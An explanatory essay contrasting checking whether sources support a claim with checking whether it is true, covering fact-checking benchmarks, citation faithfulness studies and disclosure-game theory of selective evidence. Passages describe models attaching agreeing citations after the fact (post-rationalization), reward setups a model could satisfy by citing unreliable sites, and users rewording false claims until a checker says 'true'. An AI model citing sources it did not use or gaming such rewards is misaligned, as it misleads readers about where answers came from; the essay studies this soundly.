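# Checking whether sources support a claim versus checking whether the claim is true

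## The two questions and how automated systems ask them

Fact-checking means finding out whether a statement is true and showing the evidence for the answer. Newspapers and magazines do it before they print. Organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain check statements that are already public, and since the 2010s computer scientists have been trying to automate the process. Chat assistants and search engines that answer questions with links to web pages now use much the same methods. All of this work deals with claims, which are statements about the world that a person can read on their own and that are either true or false. The two questions to ask about a claim are whether a given document supports it and whether it is true.

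A support check determines whether a document supports a claim. A person or a program compares the claim with the passage in the document that supposedly bears on it, and decides whether a reader would agree that, according to the passage, the claim holds. A truth check tries to determine whether the claim is true, and a single document may not be enough for that. For example, if the claim is that the town museum opens at ten on Sundays and the evidence is a page of the museum's website, support and truth can combine in four ways.

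| | The museum opens at ten | The museum does not open at ten |
|---|---|---|
| The page gives ten as the Sunday opening time | Supported and true: the page is up to date | Supported and false: the hours changed last month and nobody updated the page |
| The page does not give the Sunday opening time | Unsupported and true: the link leads to the ticket prices, but the doors do open at ten | Unsupported and false: the link leads to the ticket prices, and the museum is shut on Sundays |

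A support check determines a claim's row in this table, but the visitor cares about the column, which shows whether the claim is true. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out that an answer can be correct while its citations fail to support it. That is mostly a nuisance, because the visitor has the right time and a useless link. A supported but false claim is worse, because a careful visitor who follows the link finds a source that matches the answer.

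*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that carry out scientific research. It splits the checking of a machine-written report into "two separable questions", factuality and attribution (giving sources meant to support a claim). It also found that no benchmark, or standard test, covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage, and the reliability of the source.

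### Entailment and retrieval

Language technology treats support as entailment. A passage entails a claim if a person who accepted the passage would typically infer that the claim is most likely true. This is looser than entailment in logic, where the conclusion must always follow. Entailment is also directional, so "Anna lives in Lyon" entails "Anna lives in France", but not the other way around.

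*SEVA* (2026) describes a model trained to do such checks. The model receives a claim, a source text and the question "Is this claim attributable to the source?" In one example, the claim says that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, while the source text says 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The model matches the participants with the volunteers, detects the different number of countries, and returns "Not Attributable" with the advice to change 12 to 8. That verdict would be the correct answer to the question even if the study had really drawn on 12 countries and the 8 were a misprint. In that case, following the advice would introduce an error into a true claim.

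A system has to retrieve a passage before it can test entailment. An older method scores each document by the words it shares with the claim, giving extra weight to words that are rare in the collection. Newer methods use a neural network to turn every text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and then retrieve the texts whose lists are closest to the claim's. Both approaches rank documents by how closely their content matches the claim, so an outdated page about the museum's hours matches just as well as a current one. Commercial search engines do some vetting of their own, and many research systems rely on it.

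Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, now combine the two steps with writing. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search finds documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) lists three reasons for building systems this way: the model can draw on knowledge it did not get from training, it makes up less, and people can see where an answer came from. These gains are real even when the documents are wrong.

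### One claim through the pipeline

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) sets out the standard sequence of steps and opens with a claim that can illustrate them. In a presidential debate on September 29, 2020, Donald Trump said he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing". PolitiFact rated this false.

An automated system would begin with claim detection, which means picking out statements that are worth checking and can be checked. "Cubist art is beautiful" doesn't qualify because it is a matter of taste. The jobs statement qualifies, but it contains two claims, one about each administration. The system should separate them, because the statement can't be labeled simply true or false if only one claim is right.

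The next step is evidence retrieval. Suppose the search finds the figures that PolitiFact used: a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and of 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counted from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession. Verdict prediction is then an entailment problem. A gain of 450,000 contradicts 700,000, and a gain of 916,000 contradicts "nothing", so the system labels both claims as refuted.

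The last step is to write a justification, a short text that explains the verdict. It need not describe how the system reached the verdict. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) observes that many systems use one model to predict the verdict and a separate one to explain it.

Automated systems go from retrieval to verdict without checking whether the documents are reliable. In Guo and his co-authors' description, a journalist checking the jobs claim searches for sources, evaluates the reliability of each, and then compares the numbers. The automated sequence omits the second step. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states the premise: "Evidence documents are assumed to be factual". If somebody had tampered with the employment table, every later step would still run normally and could produce the opposite verdict.

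Guo and colleagues explain that most designers implicitly assume access to a trusted source, such as an encyclopedia. These designers define evidence as whatever a system can retrieve from that source, and veracity as coherence with the evidence. Under those definitions, checking support is the same as checking truth, so no experiment that uses them could show a gap between the two. *MEDIAREF* (2026) reports that systems still often take retrieved evidence at face value, although sources may be conflicting, outdated, incomplete or deliberately deceptive. Source criticism is the historian's practice of asking who wrote a document and how far to believe it. Schlichtkrull proposes a five-step sequence that places it between retrieval and verdict, and concedes that it is "not traditionally a component" of automated fact-checking.

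Human fact-checkers also judge truth from documents. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking by Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), cites an ethnography by Graves, who found that American fact-checkers establish truth by reconciling a claim with a web of accepted sources, not by comparing it directly with the world. But a truth check can always turn to another source, whereas a support check ends once someone has read the cited passage. According to *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022), journalists start by asking where a claim came from, and they go to primary sources, such as the text of a law, where they can. They can reject a claim because it rests on a satirical article, even when no document contradicts it. They also correct verdicts after publication when new evidence arrives, a stage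 that Kekatos and colleagues found largely absent from automated systems.

### How Wikipedia came to stand in for the world

The first attempts to automate fact-checking aimed to judge whether claims were true. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel collected 106 claims from fact-checking websites and defined the task as rating each one on a scale of truthfulness. In 2017 William Yang Wang gathered 12,800 claims from PolitiFact, but the journalists' evidence was not in a form a program could use, so Wang's models had to judge each claim by its wording and facts about the speaker. The field lacked a large set of claims with evidence attached.

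*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) supplied a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote short claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, as the pages stood in June 2017. They then altered many of the claims by negating them, swapping a name, or making them broader or narrower. In a separate round, annotators who had not seen the original sentence labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that supported or refuted it. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Supporting it requires two pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that describes the county as the country's most populous.

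The dataset's makers avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. They warned claim writers that some of the text might be inaccurate and told them, "It is not your job to fact check the information". Annotators were also told not to use their own knowledge. For example, they were to label "Shakira is Canadian" as NotEnoughInfo, though most people would call it false. Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, but a person can hold two citizenships.

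Wikipedia pages can contradict each other. When Thorne and colleagues examined their first system's errors, they found that one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another 42nd, so the label for a claim about the rank could depend on which page a system fetched. A claim can also become false while an old copy of the source still supports it. The guidelines include the reasoning that a visit to the UK is a visit to an EU country, which was right in June 2017 but has been wrong since early 2020. A system that consults the same copy of Wikipedia would presumably still mark UK membership as supported.

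Still, a fixed collection was very practical because a computer could score the answer to every claim and every laboratory could work on the same problem. The first system chose the right label for 50.91 percent of the test claims, but it also found the right evidence for only 31.87 percent. Finding the evidence sentences was the hardest part, and the obvious way to improve the score was to build better search and entailment models. A system could not raise its score by questioning whether Wikipedia was correct.

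Later descriptions of the task dropped the caution about labels. The same year's competition, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), asked entrants to "predict the veracity" of claims against evidence from Wikipedia. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) also defines the problem as identifying a claim's veracity from the 2017 Wikipedia pages. Guo and colleagues recommended "supported" and "refuted" over "true" and "false" because systems often do not assess the evidence itself, but by then the looser usage was common.

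FEVER's format is still the reference point, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) calls its three labels standard. Later datasets moved closer to real fact-checking. *AVeriTeC* (2023), for instance, has 4,568 real-world claims with evidence from the open web, and it adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) finds that the main benchmarks, including AVeriTeC, all give systems clean and complete evidence.

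### The prover and the verifier

FEVER systems check claims against Wikipedia, which was not written to persuade them. Outside the laboratory, someone often has a stake in the verdict. The prover presents a claim with evidence, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. A chat assistant that answers with links is a prover, and its reader is the verifier. When the assistant assesses the pages it retrieved, before answering, it is the verifier and the people who published those pages are the provers.

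The terms come from the theory of computation, where the arrangement works well. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step, and Ding and colleagues describe it as the purest case of a sound verifier. Its verdict depends only on the proof, not on who wrote it or why. Whether a passage from a web page should persuade anyone, however, depends on how its author got the information and on what other documents contain.

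People who give an automated checker claims or evidence may have a motive to deceive it. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, expect fact-checking organisations, companies watching for falsehoods about themselves, and ordinary social media users to use these checkers. They also describe a user who wants advertising revenue from a false story, such as one claiming that an earthquake was man-made, and rewords it until a checker returns "true". The user then adds the verdict to the post as an endorsement. Schlichtkrull considers people who publish pages for AI agents to find and may lie in them or leave out details.

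Support can mislead in two ways, which correspond to lying and leaving things out, though both also happen without bad intent. A source may be mistaken, out of date like the museum's page, or fabricated. Or every document may be accurate, but one that would change the verdict is missing. Under strict logic, only the first problem could arise, because a conclusion that follows from true premises stays true however many more are added. In the everyday sense of entailment, new evidence can weaken a conclusion even when the earlier evidence was accurate. For example, a table of manufacturing jobs that starts with the recovery shows a gain of 916,000 under Obama and Biden, and a reader will naturally infer that their years in office were good for factory work. Adding the recession months that came before weakens that inference, though every figure in the first table was correct.

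Checking each document more carefully doesn't fix incompleteness, because the problem is the documents that nobody retrieved. Kekatos and colleagues call the soundness of a verdict "vacuous" when counter-evidence is systematically missing. They think it is impossible to establish completeness over the open web, and suggest guaranteeing only that the system considered every qualifying document in a declared set of sources, up to a declared date.

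## What a support check establishes

A support check needs a rule for when a passage supports a claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives one that much later work refers to. When a system presents a claim s with passages P, the claim, read at time t, is "Attributable to Identified Sources" if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The definition includes the time because the truth of some claims changes over time. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true today.

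The main example is a conversation about George Harrison, the Beatles' lead guitarist. A user asks for his first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". That reply doesn't identify who "he" is or when he was 25, so it has to be rewritten to make sense on its own before anyone can check it: George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his debut album as November 1968. A reader can work out from these dates that he was 25, and so agree that the claim holds according to the paragraph.

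The test would not reveal a wrong year of birth in the paragraph, as Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge. They avoid "absolute judgments" about factuality and treat the source as a given reference. They leave source quality to complementary measures and note that a real system may choose its sources for their trustworthiness.

People can apply the rule fairly consistently. The researchers trained nine full-time annotators and had five judge each item. Annotators saw the source only after deciding whether they could understand the system's text without it, because seeing the source tempts people to fill in gaps. Across four datasets, pairs of annotators agreed on whether the source supported the text 88 to 92 percent of the time. Two of the researchers also rated a small sample and were stricter. For instance, the annotators accepted a passage about "mayer" as evidence for a claim about John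 Mayer's charity. The researchers didn't, because the difference in names left some doubt that the passage and the claim referred to the same person.

A failed support check is weak evidence that a claim is false. In one result on news articles, summaries made by copying sentences passed 99 percent of the time, but the highlights that journalists had published with the same articles passed only 54 percent of the time. It is unlikely that almost half of those highlights contained a falsehood.

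### Automating the check

A long answer contains dozens of claims, so an automated checker first has to separate them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) takes a typical approach, instructing a model to pick out the verifiable sentences, rewrite each one to make sense on its own, and split it into single claims. A second model then tests whether a passage entails each claim. The share of claims that pass is the support rate, which papers also call groundedness, faithfulness or citation precision.

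Splitting an answer into claims can go wrong if a rewritten claim adds something that wasn't in the answer, or if it still needs context to explain a term like "he" or "last year". *TriQua* (2026) tests for both faults. They seem to be rare with current models. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 machine-split claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 needed context to make sense, and three claims were missing from the split.

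Statements that pass a support check individually can still mislead together, for example if a summary puts two events in the wrong order. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries.

The entailment test is harder. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a deliberately difficult set of 624 claims with citations, many of them containing planted errors. One claim describes the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum but cites an online textbook that defines it as an infinite one. A judge that looks only for a matching topic would accept the citation, even though the textbook contradicts the claim. The researchers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both accepting bad citations and rejecting good ones. On factual support, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest,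 at 0.75. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.72 at roughly a twenty-eighth of the cost, and the difference in scores was within the margin of error.

Small specialised checkers do reasonably well too. On ClearFacts, a benchmark of 1,590 claims with sources, *SEVA* lists F1 scores of about 81 and 84 out of 100 for two checkers that return only a yes or no. SEVA's own 3-billion-parameter model scored 69, but it also explains its verdicts.

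### Scores that go by the name of factuality

Several well-known benchmarks report support rates as factuality scores. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into short statements and checked each one against English Wikipedia. A model's score is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over its biographies, with refusals excluded. ChatGPT, then a few months old, scored 58 percent.

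The paper calls this quantity "factual precision", but it measures whether Wikipedia supports a statement, not whether the statement is "globally true or false". Min and colleagues argue that truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust. They also assume that the source never contradicts itself, though they found a case where it did. One part of Wikipedia listed a single award for the director of the film *Kick*, while another credited him with several. The search engine Perplexity had repeated the second version, and the annotators marked it as unsupported.

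That case came from a sample of 30 unsupported statements by Perplexity. In seven others, the annotators found the fault only by reading a whole page, often because the page didn't mention the supposed fact. One such statement was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. The reasoning was that Wikipedia would have mentioned the donations if he had made them. That assumption is plausible for a film role, but less so for a donation.

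Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version. Its best variants came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but those scores are averages over many statements, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. ChatGPT judged single statements better than a smaller model did, but its overall scores could be further off because its mistakes were mostly wrong acceptances, which left fewer wrong rejections to offset them. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the original assumptions, including that the source doesn't contradict itself.

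The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks facts against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. As *PASS-FC* (2025) describes it, SAFE splits an answer into self-contained facts, drops those that are irrelevant to the question, and runs several searches for each of the rest. Other researchers have since used it to grade answers in specialist fields; *Confirmation bias* (2025), for example, adapted it to medical and legal cases. SAFE labels a fact by whether the search results support it, but those results are short snippets. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives two examples of the resulting errors. SAFE rejected the statement that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays because the snippets left out several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page that support it. It also concluded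 from repetitive snippets that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

Newer systems still define support relative to a set of sources. In *ElementCheck* (2026), a claim counts as supported if the search results back all of it and contradict none of it. When results disagree about part of a claim, the label is "not enough evidence". This improves on assuming that sources never conflict, but it only works for conflicts that the search finds.

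Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark checks each answer against a single document supplied with the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes the benchmark as a test of "factual accuracy" in long answers. The instructions tell the model to use only the document, and an answer fails if it contains any claim the document doesn't support, even one that corrects an error in the document.

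The current version is one of four tests in a suite that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues released in December 2025 (*The FACTS Leaderboard*). Another, FACTS Search, comes closer to a truth check. Its questions have short answers that three people independently confirmed through web searches, and a model has to find the answer with a search tool. Some models did much better on one of these two tests than on the other.

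| Model (2025) | Grounding: answers that stay within the document | Search: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% |

The two tests also differ in other ways, such as answer length, so the difference between support and truth doesn't fully explain the gaps in scores. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 15 models on grounding but thirteenth on search. The suite's overall score averages all four tests, so it mixes support and correctness.

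An answer can also get a high support rate by saying little. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy and is told that it is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". That answer is fully grounded, so the benchmark uses a separate judgement to disqualify answers that evade the question. FActScore has no such safeguard. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that would score well even though it stops at her exclusion from the succession and never explains how she became queen.

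### Whether the model used the source it cites

A reader may take a citation to mean that the answer came from the cited page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate that idea from support. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page with that sentence. It may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then attached a page that agreed. The output is identical, and a support check passes both. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. (The word "faithfulness" causes trouble here, since other papers use it for plain support.)

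Researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They recorded its cited answers to real search questions, copied a few words from an answer into a different document, and ran the question again. The model now cited the altered document for the same statement 57 percent of the time if it had previously retrieved but not cited that document, and 12 percent of the time if the document was random. These figures cover only the cases in which the model repeated its earlier statement, and they come from one model.

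Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got lower numbers. In one case, the model correctly names Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. The model switched citations in this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages.

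They also added a control that the original study lacked, counting how often the model cites a document when nobody has planted anything in it. For documents that an answer already cited elsewhere, the control rate was 100 percent, so a high raw count there would not have shown that planting had any effect. For retrieved but uncited documents, the control rate was zero, so the rates of 3 to 15 percent need no adjustment.

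The meaning of those rates is less certain. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it occurs.

Evidence from inside a model is consistent with the original interpretation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped parts of its internal state between the runs. For a question about the capital of Uganda, the decision to cite depended heavily on whether "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that a process based on shallow matching may produce the citation alongside the answer rather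 than as a result of it.

Faithfulness matters to anyone who wants to know how a system works, but it doesn't determine whether an answer is true. If a model copies a wrong opening time from a museum's outdated page, its answer is false even though the citation is faithful. A model that learned the right time in training and attached a page afterwards gives a true answer with an unfaithful citation. Answers of the second kind may even be more likely to be true, because the training data and the page are two separate sources, provided that neither was copied from the other.

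### The ceiling

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a support check can do for truth. Take all the claims that a checker passes. In some of them the support is real, and in the others the checker made a mistake. Let s be the share with real support, r the chance that a claim with real support is true, and b the chance that a claim without it is true anyway. Adding up the two groups gives the share of passed claims that are true:

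P(true) = s·r + (1 − s)·b

Suppose that s is 0.95, r is 0.8 and b is 0.6. Then P(true) is 0.76 + 0.03, or 0.79. A perfect checker would raise s to 1 and P(true) to 0.80. Eliminating the checker's last mistakes adds only one percentage point because b is well above zero, meaning that many of the claims it wrongly passes are true, like the journalists' highlights. In general, the gain from a perfect checker is (1 − s)·(r − b), which is small whenever the checker is already good.

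| | s | r | b | Share of passed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Perfect checker | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Same checker, better sources | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.885 |
| Same checker, poor sources | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.505 |
| Perfect checker, poor sources | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

These values are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As long as r is larger than b, no checker can raise the result above r. If the sources are so bad that r is smaller than b, a better checker makes the result slightly worse, because it removes claims that happened to be true and keeps those that match the bad sources. The formula treats r as fixed. In practice, a stricter checker might change the mix of claims that pass and move r a little, but it still couldn't distinguish accurate pages from inaccurate ones.

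s also depends on what share of the claims the checker receives are supported. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 20 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10 percent of supported ones. If 80 of every 100 claims have real support, it passes 72 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, so s is 72/76, or about 0.95. In Leung and colleagues' adversarial set, only about 18 percent of the claims had real support. The same checker would pass about as many unsupported claims as supported ones there, and s would fall to about 0.5. A high s measured on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how the checker will perform when somebody is trying to get bad citations through.

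Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence on s under milder conditions. They compared their automated judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted, 86 percent were grounded in the document, as were 89 percent of those that GPT-5 accepted. Accepting every answer would have given 79 percent. Since one bad claim makes a whole answer fail, s for single claims is probably higher. Better judges would clearly improve support checking at this level, but estimating r requires evidence about the sources themselves.

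### The case for stopping at support

Checking only for support can still be reasonable because it is quick. With practice, Rashkin and colleagues' annotators took an average of 73 seconds to check a conversational answer and about four and a half minutes to check a news summary. Checking whether the same claims are true could take an afternoon per claim and still end in doubt. People also mostly agree on whether a passage supports a claim, and anyone who disagrees can point to the words in the passage that the checker misread.

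A support check also works among people who don't trust the same sources. Two readers who disagree about whether a newspaper is honest can still agree on what it printed. A company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to be cautious about using its software to settle contested questions. If the software accurately reports what its sources contain, readers can judge for themselves what is true.

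Wikipedia is the best-known precedent for this approach. Under its verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, editors may not add a statement until a reliable source has published it, even if they are sure it is true. An older version stated more bluntly that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". When reliable sources disagree, editors present each side in proportion to its weight and don't decide which is right. Some editors object, and *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay on the site, argues that content must also conform to known, objective facts.

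The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because Wikipedia also has rules about the quality of sources. The same policy calls for sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy, excludes most self-published material, and requires several high-quality sources for exceptional claims. Editors can take doubtful cases to a noticeboard. Wikipedia thus puts a lot of work into raising r in the formula. It also doesn't accept its own articles as sources, because anyone can edit them, so it is an odd choice as the final authority in FEVER and FActScore.

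The main objection to stopping at support is that nobody is then responsible for checking r. Most automated systems don't vet the pages they retrieve, so judging whether a page is reliable is left to the reader, who may assume the system has already done it. Training can entrench this problem. Leung and colleagues study citation judges because developers can use their verdicts as a reward when training a model. The judges in their study score whether a source is relevant and whether it supports the claim, and a simple automatic test checks whether the link works. Since none of this measures whether the source is accurate, a model could earn the full reward while citing an unreliable site.

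A model is also unlikely to improve at something its reward ignores. Khan and Bhuyan examined three models whose developers had rewarded them for correct answers but not for honest citations. None cited more faithfully than the model it was trained from, though the study could have missed changes smaller than about 7 percentage points. Rewarding a model for citing sources that support its claims would plausibly do as little to improve its choice of sources.

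Defenders can reply that Rashkin and colleagues always meant their test to be used alongside a measure of source quality. Separate scores also show whether a system misread good pages or read bad ones accurately, which a single combined score would not. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that answer information-seeking questions, scores factuality and source credibility separately. It also found that giving models a search tool did not meaningfully improve their factuality.

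The reply succeeds if someone takes the second measurement and combines it with the first for each claim. Two averages aren't enough, because if 95 percent of a system's claims have support and 80 percent of its sources are credible, a reader still can't tell which claims rest on the other 20 percent. A publisher's credibility is also only a rough guide to r, because r concerns what a source reports on the matter at hand. The museum is an excellent authority on its own opening hours, but its page was out of date.

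## Theory of how authentic evidence can mislead when an interested party selects it

A prover who never forges or misquotes a document can still mislead by choosing which documents to cite. How misleading the selection can be depends on how many documents there were to choose from.

Suppose a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to help in any one trial, and a working drug has an 80 percent chance. Before seeing any evidence, the verifier thinks the drug is equally likely to be useless or to work. If somebody then picks one trial at random and it is positive, that result is 16 times as likely from a working drug as from a useless one (the likelihood ratio, 80/5). Since the prior odds were even, the verifier should now be 16/17, or 94 percent, sure that the drug works.

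Now suppose the manufacturer ran 20 trials, has room to cite one paper, and will cite a positive result if it has any. At least one positive result is practically certain if the drug works, but the probability is still 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, if the drug is useless. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.56, and the verifier should be only 61 percent sure that the drug works.

| Trials the manufacturer ran | Chance that a useless drug gives at least one positive result | Likelihood ratio of one cited positive | Belief that the drug works |
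|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 94% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.56 | 61% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

The cited paper is the same in every row, so a support check always gives the same result. But r, the chance that a supported claim is true, changes from row to row, and the verifier cannot tell from the paper which row applies.

The manufacturer may know much more than the paper reports. If the other 19 trials were all negative, the drug is almost certainly useless, because a working drug would have produced about 16 positive results. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, distinguish the "face-value signal" of evidence from the private information of the party presenting it. They find that evidence may mislead when the private information is strong relative to the face value. Here the face value is a ratio of 16, and the 19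 failures far outweigh it.

Asking for more papers helps if the pool of trials is small. A useless drug gives three or more positive results in 20 trials only 7.5 percent of the time, so three cited positives would justify 93 percent confidence that the drug works. With 100 trials to choose from, the same three papers would justify only 53 percent. A verifier who mistook them for a random sample would multiply three factors of 16 together and be more than 99.9 percent sure in both cases.

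Mixed results are not much of a safeguard either. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a sender whose audience can't tell whether data are missing or how much the sender saw. The sender's best strategy is roughly to pick a conclusion, possibly an inflated one, and show enough data in the proportions that conclusion would produce. For the drug, that means four positive trials and one negative. A manufacturer with 100 trials of a useless drug would have at least four positives about 74 percent of the time, and including the negative trial would make the manufacturer look candid.

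### Disclosure games and unravelling

Economists study this kind of choice with disclosure games, in which they call the prover the sender and the verifier the receiver. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and a buyer who doesn't know its quality. The game has four steps:

1. The salesman looks at his data.
2. He decides what to report. He may conceal an item or describe it vaguely, but he may not misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising.
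3. The buyer reads the report, takes the salesman's motives into account, and decides how much to buy.
4. The salesman receives a commission that rises with the quantity sold, while the buyer's benefit depends on the product's true quality.

In equilibrium, neither party can gain by changing strategy, and the buyer's conclusions fit what the salesman does. Milgrom proves that in every equilibrium of this game the salesman reveals everything relevant, including the bad news. He notes that his argument is essentially the same as one by Sanford Grossman, who published his own version in 1981.

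Suppose drug quality runs from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and every manufacturer can prove its drug's quality. If they all stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50. Manufacturers with drugs above 50 would then be underrated, so they would publish their proof. Silence would now mean a quality between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, so those above 25 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only the worst manufacturer has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Once it is complete, buyers correctly take silence to mean the lowest quality.

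This result implies that selective evidence is harmless to any verifier who thinks carefully about silence, but it depends on several assumptions. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to verify both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." A support check cannot verify such a statement, because it examines only the documents the prover submitted.

Unravelling also requires the receiver to have fine-grained choices. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, note that it can fail if the receiver only decides whether to buy, rather than how much. Suppose that a regulator approves any drug with an expected quality of at least 40. If all manufacturers stay silent, the expected quality is 50 and the regulator approves everything. Makers of good drugs already get approval, so they have no reason to reveal their quality, and makers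 of bad drugs benefit from the silence. The regulator therefore approves the 40 percent of drugs that it would have rejected with full information. An automated fact-checker with labels such as "supported" and "refuted" offers provers similarly few outcomes to compete for.

Finally, the receiver must know which way the sender would like to mislead. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) gives the example of a centrist incumbent who knows whether conditions favour a left-wing or a right-wing challenger. Voters would elect the favoured challenger if they knew which one it was, but otherwise they prefer to keep the incumbent. The incumbent gains from silence in both cases, so silence gives voters no reason to lean either way. The game also has equilibria in which voters learn the truth, but only because they interpret silence as evidence for one side. Gieczewski and Titova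 argue that such interpretations are implausible when the incumbent has the same motive to be silent whatever the truth is.

### When the verifier doesn't know what the prover holds

In 1985 Ronald Dye gave a simple reason why senders conceal evidence in equilibrium. The receiver may not know whether the sender has any, so silence could mean that the evidence is unfavorable or that there is none. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) places his model, and a 1988 version by Jung and Kwon, among those in which the sender may fail to obtain evidence.

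Suppose that each manufacturer in the example has proof of its drug's quality only half the time. Those without proof must stay silent, and the average quality of their drugs is 50. Manufacturers with unfavourable proof can stay silent too, because the buyer can't tell the two groups apart. In equilibrium, the cutoff for publishing is a quality of about 41, at which a manufacturer with proof is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Manufacturers with proof of higher quality publish it, and the others say nothing. The buyer values every silent manufacturer's drug at about 41, which is correct on average but 31 points too high for a drug that rates 10. If 90 percent of manufacturers had proof, the cutoff would drop to about 24, and it approaches zero only as the buyer becomes certain that everyone has proof.

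The same thing happens in the drug-trial example. Suppose the verifier thinks it equally likely that the manufacturer ran one trial or 20. A single cited positive then justifies a belief of about 72 percent that the drug works. That is too high if the manufacturer ran 20 trials and too low if it ran only one and reported it honestly. *Private Experimentation* cites a 2009 model by Henry in which senders whose research is hidden may do extra research to offset the receiver's suspicion that they are being selective. A manufacturer that will face this suspicion however many trials it runs may therefore have a reason to run more.

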